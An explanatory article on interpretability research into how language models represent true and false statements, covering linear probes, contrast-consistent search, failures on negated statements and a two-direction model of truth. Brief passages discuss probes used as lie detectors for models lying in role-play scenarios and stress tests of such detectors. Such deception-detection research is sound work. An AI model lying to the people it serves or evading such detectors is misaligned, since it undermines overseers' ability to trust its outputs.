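# How language models represent true and false statements: one shared signal or several

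## How researchers look for truth inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that, given a stretch of text, assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. It learns to do this from enormous amounts of writing, without labels showing which sentences are true. But a simple classifier, called a probe, can often use the model's internal activity to correctly classify a statement the model has just read as true or false. Researchers call the line in the model's internal space along which true and false statements separate a truth direction. Work on truth directions took shape around 2023, and researchers mainly disagree about whether a model has one truth signal for all kinds of statements or several that are hard to tell apart on easy examples.

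### From a sentence to a list of numbers

A language model reading the sentence "The city of Paris is in France." first splits it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. This sentence has eight tokens, one for each of its seven words and one for the full stop. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, which a stack of layers then revises. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model in Poulis, Crovella and Terzi's *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers for each token. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. With eight tokens and 32 layers, this sentence produces 256 activations, or about a million numbers.

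A layer adds to the list without replacing it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the step as two additions. Leaving out a rescaling that precedes each one, and with x for the activation that enters the layer, they are:

x′ = x + attention(x and the activations of earlier tokens)

x_next = x′ + feedforward(x′)

The running total at each token is called the residual stream. Each layer reads from it and adds to it, and after the last layer the model converts it into probabilities for the next token. The feedforward block processes each token separately, and only attention moves information between tokens. Attention consists of many heads. Each head computes a weight for every position up to the current one, then copies over a weighted average of the information at those positions.

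Information therefore flows only forward along the sentence. At "Paris" the model has no access to "France", while at "France" an attention head can read what earlier layers have gathered at "Paris". Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how models complete such facts. Early layers first add many attributes to the activation at the subject, and attention then extracts the one needed to complete the sentence. When they replaced the enriched activation at the subject's position in GPT-2 with the early, unenriched one, successful extractions fell by up to half. Completing a fact and checking one are different tasks, but both need the link between Paris and France.

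The full stop comes last, so it is the only position from which attention can reach the whole statement. Most studies of truth directions use activations from this position, and some evidence, described below, suggests that models combine information there about whether the statement is true.

### A linear probe, step by step

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the method to Alain and Bengio, who trained linear classifiers on the activations of image-recognition networks. To apply it to truth, researchers start with statements labeled true or false. Poulis and colleagues used 1,594 statements about the locations of cities, half of them true. They used 1,116 for training and held back the other 478. They ran the model on each statement, recorded the 4,096 activations at the full stop in a given layer, and subtracted the average over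 the training statements to center the data around zero.

Training searches for one weight per number. Written together, the weights form a vector w, and the probe's output for an activation h is

p = σ(w·h), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The product w·h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results to give a score. The function σ squeezes that score into the range from 0 to 1, so 2 becomes 0.88, 0 becomes 0.5 and −2 becomes 0.12. Logistic regression, the standard training procedure, adjusts w until p is high for true statements and low for false ones. The probe's truth direction is w, an arrow in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and the score measures how far along that arrow a statement lies.

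High accuracy on the training statements is very weak evidence that a probe detects truth. With 4,096 weights and only 1,116 examples, some choice of w will fit almost any labeling, even a random one. Testing on held-out statements guards against this. But those statements follow the same template as the training set, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting that Paris and France are closely associated, which is not quite the same as detecting that the sentence is true. It is therefore important to test transfer, which is how well a probe works on a kind of statement absent from its training.

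There is a simpler way to find a direction, which needs no search. Average the activations of the true statements to get μ⁺, average those of the false statements to get μ⁻, and take the difference:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The two methods can give different directions. Suppose that activations also vary with a second property that is unrelated to truth in the data, but whose direction overlaps slightly with the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts away from the truth direction to cancel the interference, which helps it separate true from false statements in that dataset. The difference of means does not correct for the interference, so it stays aligned with the truth direction.

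Researchers also need a measure of success that does not depend on the cutoff between "true" and "false" scores. They usually use AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one. If three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three false ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the true statement scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (all except 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. A value of 0 means that every false statement scores above every true one, so the probe's scores are closely tied to truth but with the sign reversed.

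A detector can have a high AUROC and still be of limited practical use. *Social Priors* (2026) fits a truth direction once, on the model Qwen3-32B, and applies it unchanged inside fifteen models. The AUROC on held-out statements ranged from 0.94 to 1.00, with a median of 0.96. But at a threshold that let through only 1% of false statements, the median share of true statements that passed was one half.

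### The experiments that set the pattern

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a supervised truth probe a few months before the study that most later work follows. They assembled 6,084 statements on six topics, including cities, inventions, animals and chemical elements. Their classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, so it was not restricted to a single direction. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy reached 71% on OPT-6.7b and 83% on Llama-2-7b, while giving OPT a few labeled examples and asking it directly got about 54%. To check for memorization, they shuffled the labels, and accuracy on the training data fell from 86% to 62.5%. The classifier was evidently using some regularity in the activations, but it was unclear whether that regularity was truth, and probes of this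 kind were soon found to fail on statements containing "not".

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, responded with cleaner data and simpler probes. They wrote short, uncontroversial statements that were easy for the model: 1,496 like "The city of Zagreb is in Japan", 354 translations from Spanish, and 1,980 comparisons such as "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four". They added a matching set of "smaller than" comparisons, negated versions of the city and translation statements, and compound statements with "both" and "either". In the city set, they drew false countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true statements, so that a sentence ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than any other.

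Researchers plotted activations from the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model along the two axes of greatest variation, and true and false statements formed visibly separate clusters within each dataset. The direction from the false cluster to the true one sometimes differed between datasets. The directions for statements about cities and for their negations were roughly at right angles, while those for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were opposite.

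Marks and Tegmark set out three explanations. The model might have no truth direction, only directions for things like number size or city–country association that correlate with truth in a given dataset. It might have separate truth directions for different kinds of statement. Or it might have one truth direction alongside other properties that correlate positively with truth in one dataset and negatively in another, so that a probe trained on a single dataset picks up a mixture of truth and those properties.

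The researchers' main evidence was that probes transferred between topics. Probes trained only on number comparisons classified the Spanish translations with at least 92% accuracy under every probing method. Apart from truth, "eighty-one is larger than fifty-four" has little obvious in common with a correct translation of *nariz*. Both might also be plausible, though, and language models are trained to predict likely text. To test this explanation, the researchers trained probes on 10,000 passages of nonfactual text that ended in either the model's top choice of token or its hundredth choice. These probes did poorly overall, especially where likelihood and truth did not match.

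Training on statements together with their opposites improved transfer further, as the third explanation predicts. If a spurious property is correlated with truth in one half of the training data and anticorrelated with it in the other, a probe gains nothing by using it. But such training would also help if the model had separate signals for affirmed and denied statements, because the probe could add the two signals together. The transfer from numbers to Spanish is harder to explain that way.

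*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) supports some of these results and qualifies others. It tests how well a classifier can do on the same tests from the wording alone, without access to activations. When trained on statements about cities and their negations, then tested on negated statements about translations, the wording classifier scored 0.50, which is chance, while the published probes had scored 0.96 and 0.99. When trained on "larger than" comparisons and tested on "smaller than" ones, it scored 0.00, presumably because it had learned which numbers go with "true" and those associations all reversed. The published probe scored 0.07 on this second test for Llama-2-13B and 0.55 for the 70-billion-parameter version. On this pair, the 13-billion-parameter model's probe therefore behaved much as if it tracked the order of the numbers rather than the truth of the comparison.

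Marks and Tegmark also intervened on the model. They gave it a few translations labeled TRUE or FALSE, followed by the unlabeled "The Spanish word 'uno' means 'floor'. This statement is:". They then copied in activations, one at a time, from a run in which the last word was the correct "one", and recorded which copies pushed the answer toward TRUE. The activations that mattered were at the changed word, at the final position, where the answer forms, and between these two, in the middle layers over the end of the statement. This third group gives researchers a reason to probe at the full stop. However, in the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2, the pattern appeared for city statements but not for translations.

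Next they changed those middle activations directly. They scaled each probe's direction so that adding it would carry the average false statement to where the average true one lay, added it while the model read a false translation, and measured how far the answer moved. A value of 0 means no effect. A value of 1 means that the model labeled false statements TRUE as confidently as it does real true ones. For the reverse test they subtracted the direction from true statements. The results for LLaMA-13B were:

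| Training data for the direction | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Cities and their denials | Logistic regression | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.72 | 1.28 |
| Cities and their denials | Difference of means | 0.95 | 1.41 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.61 | 0.60 |

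The strongest intervention took the model from an average of 77% on TRUE to 92% on FALSE. Directions from city statements changed verdicts on Spanish vocabulary, and training on opposites strengthened the effect. The table also shows that directions with similar accuracy can differ in how much they change the model's answers. The two methods classify held-out statements of the kind they were trained on about equally well, but subtracting the logistic regression direction for cities had less than a fifth of the effect of subtracting the difference-of-means direction. The last row only partly supports the paper's description of the likelihood directions' effect as much smaller. The description is right for logistic regression, but the difference-of-means version reached 0.61, compared with 0.72 for the city direction. Some of what moves the answer may therefore be plausibility.

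Marks and Tegmark concede that statements this simple cannot separate truth from similar properties, such as being widely believed. Their conclusion has broadly held up on other models. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), which covers fourteen models from six families, calls the signal "real but bounded". It reports that the more facts a model cannot produce, the more a single direction misses compared with a full linear probe.

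### What the model reads and what it writes

All but one of these experiments concern input truth, meaning whether a statement given to the model is true. Other research examines whether the model's own answer is correct. The input "The city of Paris is in Italy" is false whatever the model does next. If someone asks the model where Paris is and it writes "Italy", its output is wrong. Marks and Tegmark deliberately left answers to questions out of their definition of truth. They also left out obedience, such as giving a wrong answer when a user requests one.

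The exception is a second test by Azaria and Mitchell, on 245 sentences that OPT had generated. Their probe's best accuracy was 64%. It classified about 70% of the sentences as true, and adjusting the threshold raised the best accuracy to 71%.

Probes for output correctness are hard to evaluate because incorrect answers often have visible flaws. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) compares such probes with ten surface features of the written answer, such as its length, format and completeness. Under careful labeling on a 4-billion-parameter model, the surface features predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the probe. The models failed mostly by writing fragments, so their failures could be predicted without any internal signal of error.

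The two questions do overlap. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, found that probes trained on factual statements carried over to multiple-choice questions and to judging summaries. But a model can also write a wrong answer when its activations contain the information needed for the right one. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), probes could recover the first digit of the correct sum from activations even where the model's answer was wrong. This worked only in deeper layers, although the numbers to be added were readable in early layers, which suggests that the probes were not just doing the addition themselves. A result about one question is therefore weak evidence about the other.

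### Three meanings of "shared"

To say that a model has one shared truth signal can mean at least three things.

One shared signal can mean a shared readout, a single direction w that separates true from false statements about cities, arithmetic and translations, including negated ones. Transfer tests check for this directly by training a probe on some kinds of statement and testing it on others. If the probe transfers, a common direction exists, at least for the kinds of statement tested. One failed transfer doesn't rule out a shared readout, because the probe may have learned a feature that tracks truth only in its training data and missed a direction that works more widely, so the choice of training data matters a lot.

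A shared signal can also mean a shared computation, in which the same circuit, a particular set of attention heads and other components, checks every kind of statement. A common readout does not establish this, because every component adds its output to the same residual stream, and different components can push in the same direction. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) documents this in ordinary fact completion, where some attention heads respond mainly to the subject of the sentence, others mainly to the relation, and others to both, and their contributions add up to one answer. A model could similarly check statements about cities by recall and sums by calculation, and write both results along the same direction. Conversely, one circuit could do all the checking but write its results in different directions depending on the wording, and then no single probe would work everywhere. To find out,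 researchers have to trace the components, by copying or removing the output of individual heads and seeing whether the same ones matter for each kind of statement. The copying experiment with *uno* located where one model represents the result, but did not identify which components computed it.

Finally, it can mean a shared use, where the model's answers on all these subjects depend on the signal. A probe alone can't establish this, because it can pick up information that no later layer uses. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a criterion from recent philosophical work that addresses this gap, under which an internal state represents something only if it plays a causal role in the behavior it is supposed to explain. Researchers look for such a role by steering, which means changing activations along a direction and observing the output, and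 by removing the direction to see which behaviors fail. Steering can overstate the direction's normal influence. An effect of 1.41 in the table above means that the altered activations moved the answer further than real false statements do, so the experiment shows what the direction can do when researchers alter it, but not how much it does in normal operation. Even proof that a signal influences answers would not settle the other two questions, since several distinct signals from distinct circuits could each affect what the model says.

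## Why probes trained on affirmations fail on denials

Adding "not" to a sentence reverses its truth value but barely changes its wording, so denials are a simple test of whether a probe tracks truth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) ran this test on Azaria and Mitchell's classifier in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, and the classifier failed.

### Accuracy below chance

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the classifier, a small neural network, for the 60-layer model LLaMA 30b and trained versions of it on layers 52, 56 and 60. For each topic and layer, they trained ten networks on the other topics and kept the most accurate one. They then wrote denials of statements about scientific facts and companies, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the denials were true, so guessing would be about 50% accurate.

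| Test statements | Training statements | Layer 60 | Layer 56 | Layer 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, affirmed | Other topics, affirmed | 0.826 | 0.821 | 0.810 |
| Facts, denied | Other topics, affirmed | 0.408 | 0.373 | 0.373 |
| Facts, denied | All topics affirmed, plus denials about companies | 0.526 | 0.568 | 0.601 |
| Companies, affirmed | Other topics, affirmed | 0.722 | 0.766 | 0.742 |
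| Companies, denied | Other topics, affirmed | 0.555 | 0.460 | 0.431 |
| Companies, denied | All topics affirmed, plus denials about facts | 0.567 | 0.629 | 0.596 |

Five of the six probes trained only on affirmations did worse than guessing on denials. Adding denials about the other topic to the training data helped only a little, even though that data also included the affirmed version of every test statement.

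Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned a feature that accompanies truth in the training data but not in other data. They list candidates, such as "true and commonly believed" and "true and contains no negation". The second can't be the whole explanation, because a probe for it would call every denial false and be right about half the time. An accuracy of 0.37 means that the probe tended to call false denials true and true denials false, so the feature it had learned was still correlated with truth among denials, but negatively.

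### Denial as a training signal

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced an earlier method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), which tried to find truth by using the fact that a statement and its denial have opposite truth values. CCS was designed to train a probe without labels, because people can only label statements whose truth they already know.

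It starts from yes–no questions. "Are cats mammals?" becomes two texts, x⁺ ("Are cats mammals? Yes") and x⁻ ("Are cats mammals? No"). The model reads both, and the researchers record an activation for each. They subtract the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" texts and the average "No" activation from all the "No" texts, so that the probe can't simply detect which word came last. They then train a linear probe p to minimize, on average over the questions,

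[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. Each term penalizes a useless probe that the other would allow. The second term is 0.25 for a probe that answers 0.5 to everything, and the first term is 1 for a probe that answers 0 to everything. The loss reaches zero only if one text in each pair gets 1 and the other gets 0. It doesn't determine which text is the true one, so Burns and colleagues scored each probe under whichever labeling gave the higher accuracy, which makes 50% the lowest possible accuracy.

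Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, corrected for bias toward one answer. Logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%. In another test, when the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggested that CCS could find the correct answer in a model's activations even when the model's output was wrong.

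Levinstein and Herrmann tested CCS on LLaMA 30b with plain statements and their denials. The loss was very low, at 0.013 or less, but accuracy was only 50% to 57%. In the last layer, the probe gave affirmations an average probability of 0.97 and denials 0.04. It had learned to detect "not", which is enough to make the loss low. CCS subtracts each group's average activation to prevent this. That would nearly have worked for a linear probe, because both groups would then have the same average score. But the probes behind these figures had a hidden layer, which can detect other differences between the groups.

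Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the problem is general. Let h be 1 if a question has some yes–no property, such as mentioning an animal, and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h has a loss of 0. The first term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]², which is 0, and the second is 0 because either h or 1 − h is always 0. This holds for any such property, so truth is only one of a vast number of features that minimize the loss.

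The proof shows that such probes exist as mathematical functions, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, so they also ran experiments. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, movie reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS fell to chance on the reviews, and in many of its 50 training runs it identified the added word with 100% accuracy. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and CCS predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Standard methods without a consistency condition, such as sorting the activations into two clusters, behaved similarly. The most natural explanation is that all these methods find whatever feature is most prominent. *Cluster-norm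 for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) makes the same point about the subtraction step. CCS assumes that the most prominent difference left after removing the difference in wording is knowledge, but it may not be.

So requiring opposite answers for a statement and its denial doesn't single out truth. It also leaves the below-chance accuracies unexplained.

### Two directions instead of one

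Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offered an explanation. They collected statements on six topics, including cities, chemical symbols and Spanish translations, and wrote a denial of each. They recorded activations at the full stop in layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, and described them with a simple equation:

activation ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average activation for statements with the same topic and polarity. τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmation and −1 for a denial. The vectors t_G and t_P are the same for every statement. Bürger and colleagues call t_G the general truth direction and t_P the polarity-sensitive truth direction. They found both by least squares, choosing the pair of vectors that minimizes the total squared error of the approximation.

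The product τ·p is +1 if the two things named in a sentence belong together and −1 if they don't, whatever the sentence claims about them. "Paris is in France" is a true affirmation, so τ·p = (+1)(+1) = +1. "Paris is not in France" is a false denial, so τ·p = (−1)(−1) = +1. For both sentences about Italy, τ·p is −1. The direction t_P therefore tracks whether the two things belong together, regardless of the "not", while t_G tracks whether the sentence as a whole is true.

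In a set of affirmations p is always +1, so the two quantities are identical. True statements lie at μ + (t_G + t_P) and false ones at μ − (t_G + t_P), so a difference-of-means probe points along t_G + t_P. Training on more affirmations, even across more topics, cannot separate t_G from t_P.

Suppose for simplicity that t_G and t_P are at right angles. After subtracting μ, the probe's score for an affirmation is

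τ(t_G + t_P)·(t_G + t_P) = τ(|t_G|² + |t_P|²)

which always has the correct sign. For a denial, p is −1, and the score is

τ(t_G − t_P)·(t_G + t_P) = τ(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

The sign is now correct only if t_G is longer than t_P. The table below works this out for two choices of length.

| Statement | τ | p | τ·p | Score with t_G of length 1, t_P of length 2 | Score with t_G of length 2, t_P of length 1 |
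|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | +1 | +5 | +5 |
| Paris is in Italy. | −1 | +1 | −1 | −5 | −5 |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | +1 | +3 | −3 |
| Paris is not in Italy. | +1 | −1 | −1 | −3 | +3 |

The probe scores affirmations +5 and −5 in both cases. When t_P is longer, it gets both denials wrong by a wide margin, as in Levinstein and Herrmann's data. When t_G is longer, the same training procedure produces a probe that works on both affirmations and denials. If t_G and t_P had the same length, every denial would score 0 and the probe would do no better than chance on them.

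The equation may also explain why adding some denials helped Levinstein and Herrmann so little. If a fraction d of the training statements are denials, the difference of means points along t_G + (1 − 2d)·t_P. With equal numbers of affirmations and denials, the t_P term is zero, which is why training on opposites works. But they added only 550 denials about companies to about 16,000 affirmations, so d was about 0.03 and more than nine-tenths of t_P remained. This explanation is tentative because their probes were neural networks, which can in principle learn to treat denials separately.

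Bürger and colleagues tested the two directions on topics left out of the fit. Classifying by either direction gave high accuracy on affirmations. On denials, accuracy was still high with t_G but close to 0% with t_P, as expected if t_P tracks whether the named things belong together. For this test they centered each set of statements on its own average, which someone checking a single sentence couldn't do.

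They also checked whether two directions were enough. They averaged the activations of true and false statements for each topic and looked for the few directions that explained most of the variation between these averages. For affirmations alone, one direction explained about 60% of it. With denials included, two directions together explained more than 60%. These two were close to t_G and t_P, with cosine similarities of 0.87 and 0.93. (A cosine similarity of 1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.) Adding compound statements with "and" and "or" produced no third direction of comparable importance.

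Their full detector uses t_G together with a separate direction that detects whether a sentence is a denial, because the best cutoff between true and false is slightly different for the two polarities. It also adjusts for the length of the statement. They compared it with logistic regression and CCS:

| Test | Bürger and colleagues' detector | Logistic regression | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| New topics, affirmed and denied | 93.9% | 94.5% | 82.3% |
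| Compound statements | 75.1% | 70.2% | 69.7% |
| Lies and honest replies in role-play | 95% | 79% | 73% |

Ordinary logistic regression did just as well on new topics, because it was also trained on equal numbers of affirmations and denials. So the two-direction model is useful mainly for explaining why earlier probes failed, and only secondarily as a better detector.

The more impressive-looking role-play result rests on only 104 replies from one model, in scenarios such as an estate agent with a reason to hide termites. The first author sorted the replies by hand. Bürger has since helped to test such detectors more severely in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026). The team collected 8,916 replies from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested failed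 to flag the falsehoods reliably.

### The result depends on the model

In the two-direction model, whether a probe trained on affirmations works on denials depends on the relative lengths of t_G and t_P. Those lengths are properties of the language model, so the same probe could work on denials in one language model and fail in another.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* provides evidence of this. The researchers trained four kinds of probe on affirmations about one topic and tested them on denials of the same statements. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5, and repeated the test for six topics:

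| Model | Topics on which probes transferred to denials |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat versions | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat versions | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruction-tuned versions | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base version | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned version | 6 of 6 |

From Llama-2-13B-Chat upward, the choice of probe made very little difference. The probes also didn't create the separation themselves. On a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, probes for affirmations about animals had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 on the trained model.

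An AUROC above 0.5 is a low bar for success, since 0.51 would pass, but it is close to the right threshold for testing which of the two directions is longer. In the two-direction model, the AUROC passes 0.5 when t_G becomes longer than t_P. On this reading, more capable models put more weight on whether the sentence is right and less on whether the named things belong together. The paper separately reports that the direction for affirmations and the general direction become more alike as capability grows, which would also follow if t_P shrinks relative to t_G. However, the older and newer models differ in training data as well as capability, so these results don't show what causes the change.

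*Probing the Geometry of Truth* concludes that weaker models have no consistent truth direction and that Levinstein and Herrmann were wrong to blame the probes. The transfer test can't establish this. When a probe trained on affirmations gives inverted scores on denials, the general truth direction t_G is shorter than the polarity-sensitive direction t_P. But t_G may still exist, and a probe trained on both kinds of statement could find it.

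*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* documents such a case in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model. A direction fitted to affirmations had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmations and 0.079 on denials, an almost complete inversion. But in the same model, t_G had an AUROC of 0.954 on denials. The directions for affirmations and denials had a cosine similarity of −0.415, so they were partly opposed. If true and false statements are equally far apart in both polarities, this similarity implies that t_P is about 1.55 times as long as t_G.

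The paper also reports a test that used no polarity labels. The test paired true statements with false ones, mixing affirmations and denials, and computed the direction along which the differences within pairs were largest. That direction had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with t_P and only 0.157 with t_G. The most prominent truth-related feature in this model is therefore whether the named things belong together. A method that looks for prominent features would find that feature first, a weakness Farquhar and colleagues identified in CCS.

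This negation test covered only one model. The paper's comparison of fourteen models, all with fewer than 4 billion parameters, uses only affirmations. On 250 pairs of statements, a full linear probe had a higher AUROC than the best single direction in every model, by 0.007 to 0.150.

These figures only partly support the paper's claim that, within each family, the gap shrinks as factual knowledge increases. Knowledge here means the share of 200 facts that a model completes correctly. The larger Llama-3.2 model completes more than the smaller one (42% against 36%) and has a smaller gap (0.118 against 0.141). But the base version of Gemma-2-2b completes slightly more than the instruction-tuned version (36% against 34%) and has a larger gap (0.098 against 0.007).

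A full probe can gain from canceling interference even when there is no further truth signal to find, so a gap of this kind doesn't measure how many dimensions the signal has. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, adding a second direction to the first raised the AUROC on these pairs by only 0.003. For that model, one direction captures most of the readable truth signal in simple affirmations, and a second becomes important once denials are included.

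### One shared signal or two separate ones

The two-direction equation can describe a model with a single truth signal or a model with two. Write t_A = t_G + t_P for the direction that separates true affirmations from false ones, and t_N = t_G − t_P for the one that separates true denials from false ones. Then

t_G = (t_A + t_N)/2 and t_P = (t_A − t_N)/2

The equation would still fit perfectly if t_A and t_N were two unrelated signals, at right angles and equally strong. In that case, t_G would be their average, and a probe along t_G would be the kind of shared readout described earlier, made by adding two separate signals.

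Bürger and colleagues point out that t_A and t_N span the same plane as t_G and t_P, but they prefer t_G and t_P because of number comparisons. In LLaMA3-8B, true and false comparisons like "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two" separate along t_G but not along t_P. If the model had only an affirmation signal and a denial signal, these sentences should use the affirmation signal, because they contain no "not", and so should separate along t_P too. To separate along t_G alone, they would have to use both signals equally, which would be a strange coincidence.

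But comparisons don't behave this way in every model. In Llama-2-13B, as described above, a probe trained on "larger than" gave inverted scores on "smaller than". The same algebra can account for this if p is +1 for "larger" and −1 for "smaller". The product τ·p then indicates whether the first number is larger, and a probe trained on a single comparison word can't distinguish that from truth. So the problem can arise whenever a change of wording, not just the addition of "not", reverses which facts make a sentence true.

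There is also a logical reason not to treat t_P as a second truth signal on a par with t_G. Whether the sentence is true depends only on whether Paris and France belong together and whether the sentence contains "not", but no weighted sum of these two features can separate true sentences from false ones. Suppose a probe used only these features and computed a·(τ·p) + b·p + c. The two true sentences in the table of Paris statements score a + b + c and −a − b + c. Both scores must be positive, and they sum to 2c, so c must be positive. The two false sentences score a − b + c and −a + b + c. Both must be negative, and they also sum to 2c, so c must be negative, which is a contradiction. If a linear probe can read truth from both affirmations and denials, the model must therefore have already combined the fact with the "not". On this view, t_P represents the fact as the model has stored it and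 t_G represents the model's estimate of whether the sentence is true, and the two always agree for affirmations.

This is evidence of some computation, but perhaps not one specific to truth. In the Banana experiment, a linear probe with a low loss has to give opposite outputs for the "positive" and "negative" versions of the same prompt, so it needs a direction for the combination of the added word and the answer. A commenter on an online post about the work by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues argues that models do encode such combinations as separate directions, probably because they are useful for later steps. If models do this for such arbitrary pairs of features, it is less surprising that a probe can read the combination of a fact and "not", and t_G could be one combination among many. Good transfer to new topics doesn't show whether t_G is specific to truth, because the fact, the "not"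 and their combination could each have a direction that works across topics.

Statements with a different logical structure are a better test, and the evidence from them is mixed. Bürger and colleagues found that a direction trained on simple affirmations and denials also separated true compound statements from false ones, but their detector's accuracy fell from 93.9% on new topics to 75.1% on compounds. They then removed t_G and t_P from the training activations. A direction trained on the remaining activations for simple statements no longer transferred to compounds. When they added "and" statements to the training data, the direction transferred to both "and" and "or" statements again. Compound statements therefore carry some truth-related signal outside the plane, although it accounts for only a small part of the variation.

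## How depth, prompt and difficulty change the truth direction

Whether a probe trained on affirmations works on denials depends on the balance between t_G, a direction that tracks whether a sentence is true, and t_P, a direction that tracks whether the things it names belong together. This balance differs between language models and between layers of the same model. The truth direction also changes with the text around a statement and with how much work it takes to check the statement.

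Poulis and colleagues examined all of these effects. They used four instruction-tuned models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters, two from the Llama family and two from Gemma, and trained a separate logistic regression probe at every layer. Their statements cover nine tasks:

| Task | Example of the form |
|---|---|
| Location | The city of Lyon is in France. |
| Denied location | The city of Lyon is not in Peru. |
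| Two locations | It is the case both that Lyon is in France and Lima is in Peru. |
| Count over two cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Spain: Madrid, Seville. |
| Count over five cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Spain: Oslo, Madrid, Lima, Seville, Cairo. |
| Two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Spain and 1 in Peru: Oslo, Madrid, Lima, Seville, Cairo, Lyon. |
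| One-step arithmetic | 18 + 24 = 42 |
| Two-step arithmetic | (18 + 24) − 6 = 36 |
| Three-step arithmetic | (18 + 24)/(9 − 2) = 6 |

The city tasks all draw on the same kind of knowledge, so they differ mainly in how many facts the model must look up and how it must combine them. The results in the false equations are off by 1 to 10, so a rough estimate often isn't enough to reject them. The figures below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct unless stated otherwise.

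### From early layers to late ones

When Poulis and colleagues trained and tested probes on the same task, the probes for one or two cities became almost perfect in the early to middle layers, while those for arithmetic and longer counts performed best in much later layers.

High accuracy in an early layer can be misleading. The probe trained on affirmative statements about locations was nearly perfect on such statements from layer 8, but in layers 4 to 10 it almost always scored false denials above true ones (AUROC close to 0). In the middle layers, probes trained the same way also worked on denials.

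The two-direction equation predicts this course. Poulis and colleagues measured the share of truth-related variation in the activations that each direction explains. If t_G and t_P are at right angles, these shares are proportional to their squared lengths. A difference-of-means probe trained on affirmations then gives a true affirmation a score proportional to the sum of the two shares, and a true denial a score proportional to t_G's share minus t_P's:

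| Layer | Share of t_G | Share of t_P | Predicted score, true affirmation | Predicted score, true denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.09 | 0.38 | +0.47 | −0.29 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.33 | +0.66 | 0 |

At layer 7, t_P is about twice as long as t_G (√(0.38/0.09) ≈ 2.1), which nearly matches the earlier example where the probe got both denials about Paris wrong. At layer 12, the two shares cancel out, so the probe should do no better than guessing on denials. By layer 16, t_G explains more than t_P, so the predicted score for a true denial is positive. The predicted change of sign comes shortly after the last inverted layer. The agreement is good, although the equation gives only the sign of the scores and the calculation assumes a simpler kind of probe than the one Poulis and colleagues trained.

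Bürger and colleagues also fitted the equation at layer 12, in a closely related model. They chose that layer because it had the most variation between true and false statements relative to the variation within each group. Poulis and colleagues found that this ratio peaks at different layers for different tasks. They conclude that the two-direction picture describes a passing stage of processing rather than a universal property of truth directions. The two directions do matter equally only around layer 12, but the equation isn't limited to that stage. If the lengths of the directions change across layers, it also accounts for the inversion before layer 12 and the recovery after it.

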